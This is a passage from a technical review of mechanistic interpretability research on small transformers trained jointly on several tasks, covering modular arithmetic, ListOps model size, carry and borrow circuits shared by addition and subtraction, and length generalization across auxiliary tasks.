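| 0.3 | 47,800–62,400 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.2 | 69,400–90,000 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.1 | 149,300–232,400 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The full order held in six of the 15 runs, and only at the strongest weight decay did it hold in all three seeds. In five runs a² + b² came last. Multiplication led addition more reliably, in 12 runs. The two tied in two runs, and addition led by 100 steps in one.

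With two tasks, the gap almost disappears. At weight decays from 0.2 to 1.0, multiplication led by an average of 67 to 200 steps, about the interval between Xu's saved checkpoints. At a weight decay of 0.1, addition led by an average of 866 steps. In the text, Xu mentions only one exception at that setting, a run in which addition led by 100 steps. That run cannot account for an average of 866.

Xu attributes the order to algebra, arguing that a² + b² has a multiplicative structure and so follows multiplication closely, while addition is different in kind. The single-task runs don't show this order. At a weight decay of 1.0, addition and multiplication took about equally long to learn alone, and a² + b² was the quickest. The order must therefore come from how the tasks interact in a particular network, and it doesn't carry over to other designs. In the joint networks of Furuta and colleagues,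 which had one layer, an operator token and a single output layer, multiplication was the slowest of the three operations.

### Do the tasks use the same parts of the trunk?

Researchers can look for sharing between tasks by comparing the tasks' gradients. A task's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise its error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. At a weight decay of 1.0, Xu found cosines of 0.24 to 0.38 between different tasks, so a step that helped one task tended to help the other. These cosines are far above the 0.002 or so typical of random directions among 300,000 weights.

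At a weight decay of 0.5, the cosines between tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.18. Xu concludes that the tasks were competing for capacity as they began to generalize. The baseline cosines, between two batches from the same task, also fell, from 0.77–0.84 to 0.47–0.76, but not by enough to account for the loss of agreement between tasks. At a weight decay of 0.1, even batches from the same task agreed poorly (0.14–0.49), so a low cosine between tasks means little at that setting.

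The differences may reflect the stage of training as well as the weight decay. Xu notes that at the last checkpoint, networks trained with a weight decay of 0.5 were still partway through the transition to generalization, while those trained with 0.1 had finished it long before. The measurements also don't explain why gradients agree or conflict.

Xu takes near-zero cosines between the tasks' output layers as evidence that the network keeps the tasks apart. Each output layer has 128 × 97 = 12,416 weights, and the cosine of two random vectors of that length is typically about 0.01 away from zero. With three tasks, all the cosines lay between −0.01 and 0.008, so the layers were no more separate than random vectors, and they were already that separate before training.

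Xu also draws opposite conclusions about the trunk, writing in one place that the tasks use overlapping directions among the weights instead of separate modules, and in another that the network keeps them separate. The evidence for overlap comes from the path the weights took during training. Xu found the main directions of that path and rebuilt the finished network from usually only four to eight of them, with accuracy above 90 per cent on every task.

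*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) extends this analysis to networks of up to 2.2 million parameters. Removing any one of the first three directions ruined all three tasks. The tasks could still use separate circuits, because each direction covers every weight in the network. If two circuits with no neurons in common develop at the same time, a single direction can describe the growth of both, and removing it damages both.

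A more selective test in the same paper points to separation. Xu identified the ten weight directions to which one task's error was most sensitive and removed them from the trained network. Removing the directions for addition cut accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points, while accuracy on the other tasks stayed within one point of its original level. Selectivity scores were above 0.96 on a scale from 0, where the other tasks lose as much accuracy as the target task, to 1, where they lose none.

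Part of that selectivity is built into the design, because damage to addition's own output layer can't affect the other tasks. Inside the trunk, the scores were lower, at 0.65 to 0.88, meaning that the other tasks lost about 6 to 21 per cent as much accuracy as the target. The tasks therefore seem largely separate within the trunk, with some overlap. This is the best evidence in these papers on the question, but it comes from directions spread across many weights and doesn't identify any shared heads or neurons.

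### Does a² + b² reuse addition?

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) makes the most specific claim of reuse. A network could compute a² + b² from a sum and a product, because a² + b² equals (a + b)² − 2ab. Xu asked whether a network that learns a + b, ab and a² + b² together does this.

Xu took the directions in which the attention weights change most over 20 successive training steps, shifted the weights slightly along one of them, and measured how much the trunk's output changed for each pair of numbers. If the changes rise and fall regularly as the answer increases, they have a frequency, as the embeddings do.

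In a network trained only on addition, the changes clustered around frequencies 25 and 26. A single frequency accounted for up to 40 per cent of the variation, whereas each would have accounted for about 2 per cent if the variation were spread evenly. For multiplication, a clear frequency appeared only after Xu arranged the numbers by discrete logarithm, which supports Nguyen's account of how networks multiply.

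A network trained only on a² + b² had 9 per cent of its variation at frequency 26. In the three-task network, the share for a² + b² was 20 per cent, and 26 had become the strongest frequency for that task. Xu concludes that the network had come to use part of its addition circuit for a² + b². Four-fifths of the variation was still at other frequencies.

Xu identified 26 as addition's frequency in a network that learned addition alone, but a joint network may use a different frequency for addition. A stronger test would compare a² + b² with addition inside the same joint network. The three-task result also seems to come from one network, because its tasks generalized at the same steps as those of a single seed in Xu's earlier study.

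A second analysis tested whether patterns from addition and multiplication could predict the changes for a² + b². Together they explained at most 4 per cent of the variance. Adding cross-terms, which multiply an addition pattern by a multiplication pattern, raised this to 16 per cent. Xu argues that the cross-terms help a² + b² in particular, as they should if the network combines the two operations. But they also raised the explained variance by about 10 percentage points for plain addition and plain multiplication, almost as much as the 12 points for a² + b². Most of the gain may come from fitting more terms.

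Xu proposes a more direct experiment that trains networks on a² + b² alongside only addition, only multiplication, or both. If frequency 26 became prominent only when addition was present, the case for reuse would be much stronger.

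## How an easy task lets a smaller network learn a hard one

Joint training mostly hindered the modular networks of Furuta and Xu, though a few mixtures helped. Two earlier studies, one on ordinary arithmetic and one on matrices, had also found both gains and losses, but neither measured whether joint training changes how large a network has to be. A later study measured this and found that adding a second task can let a smaller network learn the first.

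### Gains and losses in two early studies

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues trained a network of about 10.6 million parameters on five operations, with numbers written digit by digit. The training data held 10,000 examples each of addition, subtraction, sines and square roots, and 3,000 of multiplication, in random order. The researchers compared this network with others trained on one of the five sets alone:

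| Operation | Trained alone | Trained jointly | Trained jointly, with solved problems in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 84.1% | 88.0% | 96.5–97.1% |
| Subtraction | 80.0% | 72.8% | 79.6–81.8% |
| Multiplication | 4.6% | 14.3% | 15.4–19.6% |
| Sine | 35.0% | 34.7% | 32.6–34.4% |
| Square root | 19.9% | 27.4% | 25.6–26.7% |

Multiplication had the fewest examples, and its accuracy tripled but stayed low. The other operations may have given the network practice with digits that it could not get from 3,000 multiplication examples.

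The drop in subtraction accuracy may be partly an effect of the test. In the first two columns each problem stood alone, whereas in joint training one problem usually followed another. When solved problems came before the question, accuracy on subtraction returned to about its single-task level, and it hardly mattered which operation they used. Accuracy was even slightly lower after examples of subtraction than after examples of anything else, so the solved problems probably helped by making the test more like training, not by teaching the operation. The comparison still favours the joint network a little, because Lee and colleagues found that a network trained only on addition also improves with solved problems in the prompt.

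*Linear algebra with transformers* (Charton, 2021) used seven operations on matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Four were basic: swapping rows and columns, adding two matrices, multiplying a matrix by a vector, and multiplying two matrices. Three were advanced: finding a matrix's eigenvectors (the directions that it only stretches or shrinks), finding its eigenvalues (the amounts of stretching), and inverting it. A token at the start of each problem named the operation, and each mixture contained its operations in equal proportions. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 per cent of the true one.

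| Operations trained together | Basic operations | Eigenvalues | Eigenvectors | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four basic | 100% on all four | – | – | – |
| Four basic, eigenvalues | 100% on three, 26% on matrix times vector | 80% | – | – |
| Four basic, eigenvalues, eigenvectors | 100% on all four | 3% | 0% | – |
| All seven | 100% on all four | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Three advanced | – | 100% | 22% | 0% |

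In the second row, the network multiplied two matrices perfectly but got only a quarter of the matrix-vector products right. This is odd because multiplying two matrices means multiplying the first by each column of the second, and each of those steps is a matrix-vector product. A trained network can therefore fail to use one algorithm for two operations even when it would work for both. The failure may have been an accident of one training run, since it disappeared when eigenvectors were added to the training tasks.

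Accuracy on eigenvalues may have collapsed because the joint networks saw too few eigenvalue examples. The table doesn't establish that they lacked capacity. Eigenvalue problems made up a third of the examples in the last mixture, where the network solved them all, but only a sixth in the mixture where accuracy first fell to 3 per cent. Networks trained only on eigenvalues needed about 40 million examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy on matrices of the same size.

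Limited capacity better explains a result in *Too Big to Think* (2025), which combined arithmetic with facts about capital cities. When the networks trained on arithmetic alone, only the smallest solved held-out problems. After joint training, it failed on those problems and scored below 40 per cent on addition and subtraction overall. The paper attributes the drop to a lack of capacity to memorize the training data. An unrelated second task thus burdens a small network, so it is more surprising that some second tasks reduce the size a network needs.

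### Finding the smallest network that learns a task

In *Small Models, Smarter Learning*, Csaba Both and colleagues (2025) measured that size directly using ListOps, a dataset of nested operations on lists of numbers. The operations include maximum, median, sum and product, and sums and products wrap around at a modulus.

One example of a nested expression is the sum of 7 and the maximum of 3, 12 and 18, modulo 20. The maximum is 18, and 7 + 18 = 25, which wraps around to 5. The training text includes such intermediate steps, so the network doesn't have to solve a whole expression at once. The networks are tiny recurrent transformers, which pass their vectors through the same weights several times. This gives them more steps of computation without more parameters.

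The learning transition is the smallest model size at which a task is learned. Accuracy rises over a range of sizes, so the transition needs a cut-off. The researchers trained networks of different sizes and fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to their accuracy. They took the size at which the curve reaches 80 per cent of its final accuracy. In symbols, with x for model size on the scale of the fit, the curve is

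$$A(x) = \frac{A_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(x - x_0)}}$$

where x₀ is the midpoint and s is the steepness. The curve reaches 80 per cent of its maximum when the exponential term equals 1/4, which gives

$$x = x_0 + \frac{\ln 4}{s} \approx x_0 + \frac{1.39}{s}$$

Many plots in the appendix instead use a cut-off of 50 per cent, which is the midpoint x₀. The choice of cut-off can change the ratio between the sizes for two tasks, because if accuracy rises more gradually on one task, its 80 per cent mark lies further beyond its midpoint.

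The sum was the hardest operation to learn. One likely reason is that the network can always pick a maximum, or a median of an odd number of values, from the numbers in the list, whereas the sum usually isn't among them.

### The product helps the sum, but not when the modulus is prime

At non-prime moduli, a network that learned sums and products together could be 3.6 times smaller than one that learned sums alone. The uncertainty is large (± 1.6), and one of the paper's figures shows a gain of 2.5. At prime moduli, the product brought no gain. The alternating sum, such as a − b + c − d, also brought no gain.

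The gain at non-prime moduli is hard to explain if the network learns a separate mechanism for each operation, because training on the product as well should then have required a larger network.

The easy task must have changed which solution training reached. Networks trained on both tasks learned addition at a smaller size than networks trained on addition alone needed, so the smaller networks can hold a solution that training on addition alone does not find. A shared circuit therefore does not fully explain the gain either.

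This also makes sense of the result for the alternating sum. If both kinds of sum are equally hard to discover, training on both does little to help the network find a circuit they could share. The alternating sum would otherwise seem the best possible partner, because subtraction can reuse almost all of addition's circuit in the Clock algorithm, and perhaps the network did use one circuit for both.

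### Why even and odd numbers matter

Both and colleagues explain the difference between prime and non-prime moduli by parity, whether a number is even or odd. In ordinary arithmetic, the sum of two even numbers is even. This still holds modulo 20, because wrapping around subtracts an even number. For example, 14 + 12 = 26, which becomes 6. It can fail modulo 43, because wrapping around subtracts an odd number. For example, 30 + 20 = 50, which becomes 7.

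The same reasoning covers other divisors. If d divides the modulus n, the remainder of a sum on division by d depends only on the remainders of the two inputs:

$$\big((a+b) \bmod n\big) \bmod d = \big((a \bmod d) + (b \bmod d)\big) \bmod d$$

With n = 20, this works for the divisors 2, 4, 5 and 10. A prime modulus has no divisors except 1 and itself, so there are no such partial answers.

Partial answers can greatly reduce what a network has to store. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders on division by 4 and by 5 determine a number from 0 to 19. A network could add the remainders by 4 and the remainders by 5 separately, then combine the results. This would require 16 combinations for 4 and 25 for 5, or 41 in total, instead of the 400 entries in the full addition table. There is no evidence that the networks add in exactly this way, but the example illustrates why a network that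 represents divisors could need fewer parameters.

The embeddings suggest that joint training leads networks to represent divisors. Networks trained on sums and products separate even numbers from odd ones and also group numbers by other divisors. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* reports that the embeddings of networks trained only on sums do not capture the structure of the numbers, and suggests that these networks may be memorizing.

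A network can discover parity much more easily from products than from sums, although parity applies to both and the network could in principle discover it from sums alone. For any first number, as the second runs through all 20 values, the sum takes every value exactly once, so one input alone gives no information about the answer. But if the first number is even, every product is even, and if it is 4, the only possible products are 0, 4, 8, 12 and 16. A network can therefore improve its guesses on products by treating the even numbers alike, before it has learned to combine two inputs. On sums, the parity of one number is useless until the network also has the parity of the other and a rule for combining them.

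When the modulus is prime, this advantage disappears. Multiplying any number except 0 by every possible second number again gives each answer exactly once. The operations that helped and those that did not differ in the same way:

| Partner of the sum | What one input reveals about the partner's answer | Effect on the size needed for sums |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating sum | Nothing | No gain |
| Product, prime modulus | Nothing, unless the input is 0 | No gain |
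| Product, non-prime modulus | Which divisors of the modulus must divide the answer | About 3.6 times smaller |
| Maximum, with median | For maximum, the smallest value the answer can have | About 7 times smaller, with these two learned first |

The pattern fits all four rows, but it is an after-the-fact explanation based on only four cases, so it could fail on the next partner task someone tries.

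### Does the second task cause the gain?

Learning products might create the clusters in the embeddings without affecting addition. To test whether the partner task itself matters, the researchers trained networks on sums and products first, then on sums alone. These networks got over 95 per cent of sums right, compared with about 15 per cent for networks trained only on sums from the start. Both kinds of network ended up training on the same task, but they began learning it from different starting points.

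Such a change of task can easily erase earlier learning. When Lee and colleagues trained a network that could add three-digit numbers only on four-digit sums in the usual format, it lost its ability to add shorter numbers. By contrast, a representation of divisors remains useful after the switch from sums and products to sums alone, so the later training may preserve it even if the ability to multiply fades.

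Pretraining on maximum and median worked even better, and networks seven times smaller could then learn sums. This result limits what parity can explain, because both operations depend on the order of the numbers, and neither wraps around at the modulus or depends on divisors. Finding a maximum requires distinguishing larger numbers from smaller ones, such as 18 from 12, so training on it favors embeddings arranged by size. That arrangement would be a useful starting point for modular addition, since the simplest circle in the Clock algorithm has the numbers in their usual order. Learning the maximum can also help a network match the same numbers written in two vocabularies.

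The first version of the paper suggests that the two kinds of structure are connected. It reports that networks trained on sums together with operations such as maximum and median develop number-like embeddings and a strong ability to tell even numbers from odd ones. Order might help a network discover parity, since even and odd numbers alternate. But if order is the reason, maximum and median should also help at prime moduli, where the product does not.

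A third test replaced the addition table with a shuffled one, which has the same number of entries but no longer follows the rules of arithmetic. A network that only memorizes should do about equally well on both tables, while one that relies on the structure of numbers should do much worse on the shuffled table.

The paper gives the accuracy on the shuffled table as 60 per cent in the text but around 20 per cent in the captions of three figures. Both are far below the 95 per cent that networks reached on real sums after the switch from sums and products, which suggests that structure matters. How much it seems to matter depends on which number is right. If a network can memorise 60 per cent of an arbitrary table, it might also be memorising many of its answers to real sums, whereas at 20 per cent memorisation would account for far fewer of them.

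The researchers also tried permutation groups. A permutation is a reordering of a set of items, and two permutations combine when one follows the other, much as two numbers combine in a sum. Unlike in a sum, the order can matter, because swapping the first two items and then the last two gives a different arrangement from swapping the last two first. Permutations also have parity, since each takes either an even or an odd number of swaps, and two even ones always combine into an even one. If joint training helped with permutations, that would show that the effect is not limited to numbers, and the explanation based on parity could still hold.

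Both and colleagues do report a gain, but again give conflicting figures for its size. According to the text, joint training reduced the model size by a factor of five to six. In a plot in the appendix, the two transitions are at about 1,100 and 1,900 parameters, a factor of only 1.7. The discrepancies don't change the direction of the effect, and the results from the curriculum and from pretraining on maximum and median don't depend on them, but they make the exact factors unreliable, especially for comparing groups of tasks.

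### Shared embeddings or a shared circuit

These experiments show that training on a second task can change how a network represents numbers and how small it can be and still learn the hard task. They don't show that the network uses one circuit for both tasks, because the evidence about its internals comes mainly from the embeddings, which two tasks can share without having any neurons in common.

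Beyond its results on embeddings, the first version of the paper reports that networks trained only on sums rely more on their MLP layers, while jointly trained ones make more use of attention. This suggests that the two kinds of network compute sums differently. It would also fit a move away from memorizing, since MLP layers are a natural place to store a table of sums. But heavier use of attention doesn't show which heads carry out which step, or whether the same heads serve both operations. To establish that the operations share a circuit, researchers would have to trace it in these networks by ablation or patching.

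A network of a few thousand parameters could plausibly pass a test of addition by memorizing the answers. A table of sums modulo 20 has 400 entries of about 4.3 bits each, or roughly 1,700 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, the table would fit in about 480 parameters. The table for modulo 43 would take about 2,800. These rough figures exclude the parameters a network needs to read its input and write out the steps.

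Some networks learn the structure without a partner task. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied learned its circles from sums alone, with a prime modulus, but it was far larger than these networks and kept training long after it had memorized its examples. The partner task therefore seems to matter most for networks near the smallest size that can hold a solution, where training on sums alone often fails to reach one.

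The source of gains on visual tasks is also uncertain. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that a small recursive network of fixed size needs less computation to reach the same performance on grid puzzles when it trains on many of them jointly. According to the paper, this suggests that the puzzles share concepts, although much of the joint learning may concern grid sizes and colours rather than the transformations that solve the puzzles.

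## How addition and subtraction share carry circuits, and how skill with long numbers transfers

The modular networks read each number as a single token, so they never had to carry. When a network works digit by digit, one digit of the answer can depend on digits far to its right. Carrying in addition and borrowing in subtraction are almost the same problem, so the two operations are a good place to look for a shared circuit.

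### Carrying and borrowing as one problem

In 457 + 345, the units 7 and 5 add up to 12, so they produce a carry whatever the other digits are. The hundreds, 4 and 3, can't produce one, even if a carry reaches them. The tens, 5 and 4, add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. The carry from the units raises the 9 to 10, so the tens digit of the answer is 0 and a carry moves on to the hundreds, making the total 802.

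In 843 − 345, the units digit 3 is smaller than 5, so the units borrow from the tens. The tens digits are both 4, so they borrow only if the units did. Here the units did borrow, so the tens digit of the answer is 9 and the tens take 1 from the hundreds. The answer is 498.

| What the pair does | In addition | In subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Produces a carry or borrow | The digits add up to 10 or more | The upper digit is smaller |
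| Produces none | They add up to 8 or less | The upper digit is larger |
| Passes on what comes from its right | They add up to exactly 9 | The digits are equal |

One rule covers both operations. Number the pairs from the right, starting at 0, and let Tₙ be 1, 0 or U (for "uncertain") in the three rows of the table. The carry or borrow that leaves pair n is then

$$V_n = \begin{cases} T_n & \text{if } T_n \neq U \\ V_{n-1} & \text{if } T_n = U \end{cases}$$

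The units have nothing to their right, so an uncertain units pair counts as 0.

Subtraction can be turned into addition. For 843 − 345, replacing each digit of 345 with 9 minus that digit gives 654. Then 843 + 654 + 1 = 1498, and dropping the leading 1 leaves 498. Digits that were equal in the original problem now add up to 9, and a carry means that the original pair did not borrow. A network could therefore subtract with an addition circuit after changing only the second number, much as reflecting the second number turns modular addition into subtraction.

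With random digits, only one digit pair in ten passes on a carry or borrow that it receives. Long chains of carries or borrows are therefore rare, and a network can be right most of the time without handling them. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes an earlier one-layer network that reached 99 per cent accuracy but gave 901 for 555 + 446, instead of 1001. For each digit, the network used only the carry that the neighbouring pair produced by itself, so the carry from the units reached the tens but not the hundreds.

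Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found a likely reason in another one-layer network, where each head covered only three adjacent digits, too few for a long carry chain. They left out subtraction because they considered it similar to addition, but whether a network treats the two as similar has to be tested.

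### An algorithm that works from left to right

Quirke and his co-authors trained 46 small transformers of about 10 million parameters on addition, subtraction or both, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The networks write the highest digit first, so in 555 + 448 = 1003 they must work out the carry from the units through the tens and hundreds before writing the 1. To make such chains of carries common enough to learn, the researchers built rare cases into 60 per cent of the training problems. The networks could not memorize the answers, because there are 10 billion five-digit problems and every training step used new ones.

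The algorithm that Quirke and colleagues derived from the accurate networks starts before the network has read all the digits. In 457 + 345, the hundreds pair is complete once the network reads the 3, and its state is 0. The 4 completes the tens pair, whose state is U, and the final 5 settles whether that pair carries. To merge two neighbouring states, the algorithm keeps the left one unless it is U, in which case it takes the right one. The result is the same whichever neighbours merge first, so the network doesn't have to start from the units as people do.

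Each answer digit then needs two ingredients, the pair's own sum or difference without its tens digit, and the carry or borrow from the right:

$$A_n = (D_n + D'_n + V_{n-1}) \bmod 10 \qquad A_n = (D_n - D'_n - V_{n-1}) \bmod 10$$

Unlike adding two positive numbers, subtracting one from another can give a negative answer. For example, 345 − 843 is −498, and its digits come from subtracting 345 from 843. The algorithm therefore computes both differences for each pair of digits and uses the borrow from the leftmost pair to choose the sign. A network that handles both addition and subtraction also has to read the plus or minus sign in the question.

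### The same steps in 27 networks

The researchers set a standard of fewer than ten errors in a million test problems. Of the 46 networks, 29 met it: 13 that only add, 2 that only subtract and 14 that do both.

An automated search looked for every sub-task in every network. It treated each head or MLP layer at each token position as a separate node. To count as a candidate for "state of the tens pair", for example, a node had to attend to both tens digits and come before the nodes that use its result. Its outputs also had to fall into three clusters, one for each state. Ablating the node then had to cause the expected errors. A six-digit network has to meet more than 30 ordering constraints. In all 27 accurate addition and mixed networks, the search found every required sub-task in a valid place.

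The networks differed in which head did which job and in how many spare copies they had. Some also computed a simple two-state carry that the algorithm doesn't need.

A search for nodes with expected roles could find matches too easily, because a network has many nodes. Quirke and colleagues checked this in a five-digit addition network by leaving the 48 nodes on their map intact and replacing the outputs of the other 104 with averages. The network kept 94 per cent of its accuracy, but lost all of it when the 48 intact nodes were chosen at random.

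The same check showed that the map of the mixed networks was incomplete. The mapped nodes preserved about 90 per cent of accuracy on addition, but at six digits they preserved only about half on subtractions with a positive answer and 37 per cent on those with a negative answer. The missing nodes were heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow. Single ablations had missed them because several heads deliver the same borrow, so removing any one has almost no effect. Restoring about ten nodes brought subtraction back to at least 94 per cent.

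Patching gave more direct evidence in four networks, two for addition and two mixed. Swapping in an activation that differed only in the deciding carry changed only the answer digit that depends on that carry. However, the networks finish working out a long chain of carries only around the time they write the digit that needs it, while the written algorithm finishes by the equals sign.

### What each head does for each operation

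To test whether a network learning subtraction would reuse an addition circuit, the researchers copied a trained addition network into the first two layers and first three heads of a larger, untrained one. They then trained the larger network on 80 per cent subtraction problems and 20 per cent addition problems.

In one such network, ablation showed how many of the nodes in use mattered for each kind of problem:

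| Kind of problem | All 96 nodes in use | The 48 inserted nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 |

Addition uses 42 of the 48 inserted nodes and positive-answer subtraction uses 40, so at least 34 nodes, most of the addition circuit, must serve both.

The map of a six-digit mixed network assigns jobs to individual heads. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, its four first-layer heads divide the work as follows:

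| First-layer heads | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Carry from the tens | Borrow from the tens | Borrow, with the two numbers swapped |
| Second and third | Sum of the hundreds | Difference of the hundreds | Difference, with the two numbers swapped |
| Fourth | Operator and answer sign | Operator and answer sign | Operator and answer sign |

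The heads compute all three versions at once, and later layers select one. Addition and subtraction also share the last step. When the researchers ran a subtraction but patched in the state that controls the selection from an addition run, the network output the correct addition digit 96 per cent of the time.

Inserting an addition circuit makes reuse likely because the addition weights are already there. But networks that learned addition and subtraction from scratch also had heads that served both, so joint training leads to shared heads even without an inserted circuit.

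In the six-digit mixed network, addition and subtraction go through the same components in the same steps, but the heads store "carry 1" and "borrow 1" as almost unrelated signals. The cosine between the carry and borrow directions is only about 0.21, while the borrow directions for the two kinds of subtraction have a cosine of about 0.9. If the network subtracted by turning the problem into addition, we would expect the carry and borrow signals to be closely related. This measurement comes from one network and one random seed.

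Large language models may share less between addition and subtraction. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compared the 100 most important MLP neurons for each digit position in pretrained models and found that the two operations had only 9 to 20 per cent in common. Those experiments avoided problems with carries, so they provide little evidence about carry circuits. They also compared individual neurons, whereas Quirke and his co-authors treated whole heads and MLP layers as nodes.

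### The trouble with subtraction alone

Only two of the seven networks trained on subtraction alone met the standard. The table gives subtraction errors per million problems, with two numbers where the researchers tried two seeds:

| Digits | Subtraction alone | Mixed, from scratch | Mixed, starting from an addition network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,689 | 0 | 52 |
| 6 | 2 and 3,889 | 0 | 0 to 5 |
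| 7 | – | 6 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 and 487 | 7 | 1,196 |
| 9 | – | 33 | 4 |
| 10 | 6,672 | 295 | 7 |
| 11 | – | 13 | 1,120 |
| 12 | 2,175 | 10 | – |

Mixed networks usually subtract better than subtraction-only networks, but differences in size and training make it hard to attribute this to transfer from addition. The mixed networks trained from scratch all had an extra layer and an extra head. Two others, which started from an addition network, are the fairest comparison because they had the same two layers and three heads as the subtraction-only networks. They made 52 errors at five digits and 5 at six, but they also trained for 10,000 steps longer, not counting their earlier addition training.

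At six digits, the same design made 2 errors with one seed and 3,889 with another, so size alone can't explain the failures. A network of that size can hold a nearly perfect solution, but training doesn't always reach it. The small ListOps networks had the same problem when trained only on sums, and adding a second task helped.

Starting from an addition network was not consistently better than starting from scratch. It did better at 9 and 10 digits but far worse at 8 and 11. Addition was also worse at those two lengths, with 11,066 errors per million at 11 digits. Each result comes from a single run, and the designs differ slightly.

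The researchers also tried to hold the inserted parts fixed by copying the original weights back every 100 steps. When they reset only the attention heads, a six-digit network still made just 8 subtraction errors per million. When they reset the MLP layers as well, it made 3,120 subtraction errors per million, but only 17 addition errors. The attention pattern that finds the right digits apparently works for both operations, while the MLP layers have to change for subtraction. This may partly explain why a frozen addition body failed at subtraction in the modular experiments of Furuta and colleagues.

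### Length generalization

All of these networks worked with a fixed number of digits. A harder test is length generalization, which requires correct answers on inputs longer than any in training for that task. A network can fail this test because it never learned a general rule, or because its training didn't include the later positions and it can't locate the digits there.

Li and McClelland removed the second obstacle in their experiment with copying, reversing, grouping and sorting. They trained on lists of up to 25 items and tested on up to 50. They labelled the items in each list with random numbers from 1 to 50, in ascending order, instead of numbering the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on. High labels therefore appeared even in short lists. The near-perfect sorting of longer lists depended on these labels. With two standard ways of numbering positions, networks of the same design placed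 only 57 and 73 per cent of the items correctly.

In their joint network, one second-layer head attended to the first item of the next group, such as the first square after the last circle, in all four grouping and sorting tasks. Removing it lowered accuracy on those tasks. The task-token vectors also reflected similarities between tasks, with those for the two sorting tasks close together. This is good evidence that the tasks share computation on long inputs. It doesn't show that skill with long inputs transfers between tasks, because the network trained on the same lengths for every task.

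### Addition learns to handle longer numbers from subtraction

In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers on a main task with short inputs and on one or two auxiliary tasks with longer inputs. They wrote the digits of both the numbers and the answers in reverse order, so the network could work out carries from the units upwards.

A network trained only on additions of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. In the best runs, a network trained on the same additions plus subtractions of up to 32 digits could add numbers of up to about 32 digits.

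| Main task, with training length | Auxiliary task, with training length | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 | Subtraction, 32 | Yes |
| Addition, 16 | Digit sums without carries, and the positions of the carries, 32 | Yes |
| Addition, 8 | Multiplication by a three-digit number in written steps, 16 | Yes |
| Addition, 16 | Copying the first number, 32 | No |

The two auxiliary tasks in the second row together contain everything addition needs. For 457 + 345, the digit sums without carries are 7, 9 and 2, and the carries go into the hundreds and tens places. Adding 1 in those two places gives 8, 0 and 2. Transfer was weaker with only one of the two tasks, and the digit sums helped more than the carries did.

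The last row is a control in which the problems look exactly like long additions, but the network only has to repeat the first number. Addition did not improve, so seeing long inputs is not enough. However, copying never uses the second number, while addition requires the network to find the matching digit in each number at every position. Subtraction and digit sums also train this skill, so transfer could come mainly from lining up digits and not from the carry circuit. That would fit with digit sums helping more, and with long carry chains being rare in random problems. A better control would use both numbers but involve no arithmetic, such as copying the larger digit of each pair.

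Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, where the auxiliary task had no training examples either, so the network had not learned a rule for numbers of any length. Transfer worked best when the two training lengths differed by no more than a factor of two, so training on very long subtractions did not extend addition to the same length.

Results varied widely between runs. Cai and colleagues trained with five seeds on the same data, so only the starting weights differed, and some runs showed little transfer. Accuracy on additions of 17 to 32 digits also rose and fell within a single run, while accuracy up to 16 digits stayed high. Different runs may have produced different algorithms that give the same answers on short inputs. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports such a split in small sorting networks with one head per layer. With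 two heads per layer, all of its networks handled longer lists.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) found only a temporary gain from adding long additions to multiplication training. The additions slightly improved results on longer problems after 250 steps, but after 800 steps multiplication generalized just as well without them.

### Strings, mazes and distances

Transfer also occurred outside arithmetic. A network trained to copy strings of up to 16 characters could copy longer ones when it also learned to look up which character follows a given fragment. On a task that combines reversing a string with swapping upper and lower case, the network did better when it also trained on each operation separately with longer strings.

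Reversing, the control for the string tasks, did not help with copying. Cai and colleagues call the two tasks unrelated, but both require the network to find each character once and write it out, and in Li and McClelland's network the vectors for copying and reversing were similar. "Related" therefore has no clear meaning before the experiment, and the theory needs a way to predict which tasks will help.

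The maze tasks used paths on an 8 × 8 grid, and length meant the number of connected squares. One task was to find the shortest path between two points, and the other was to write out a search that follows one branch and backtracks from dead ends. Training on larger mazes in either task improved performance on larger mazes in the other, even though the shortest path is harder to learn.

Training on a second task can also make results worse. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the total input length fixed and varied how far back the network had to look. In one task the network copied ten numbers after a delay, and in the other it copied only the even ones. The two tasks used different training delays. Joint training mostly worsened results at untrained delays in networks with rotary position encoding, a standard method that represents the distance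 between tokens by rotating vectors. In networks with no position encoding, it improved results at delays somewhat outside the training range and worsened them at larger ones.

Cai and colleagues found the reverse for length transfer, which was much better with rotary positional encoding than with no positional encoding. The tasks differ too much to settle which method is better for transfer in general. Nevermann and Gros measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the tasks competed for the same attention heads.

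### More language training, better length generalization

Pretraining on ordinary text can serve as the auxiliary task. Cai and colleagues took versions of SmolLM-360M, a 360-million-parameter language model from Hugging Face, from several stages of its pretraining, between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps. They briefly trained each version on short examples of either addition or shortest-path problems. Versions that had trained longer on text and code did better on longer problems.

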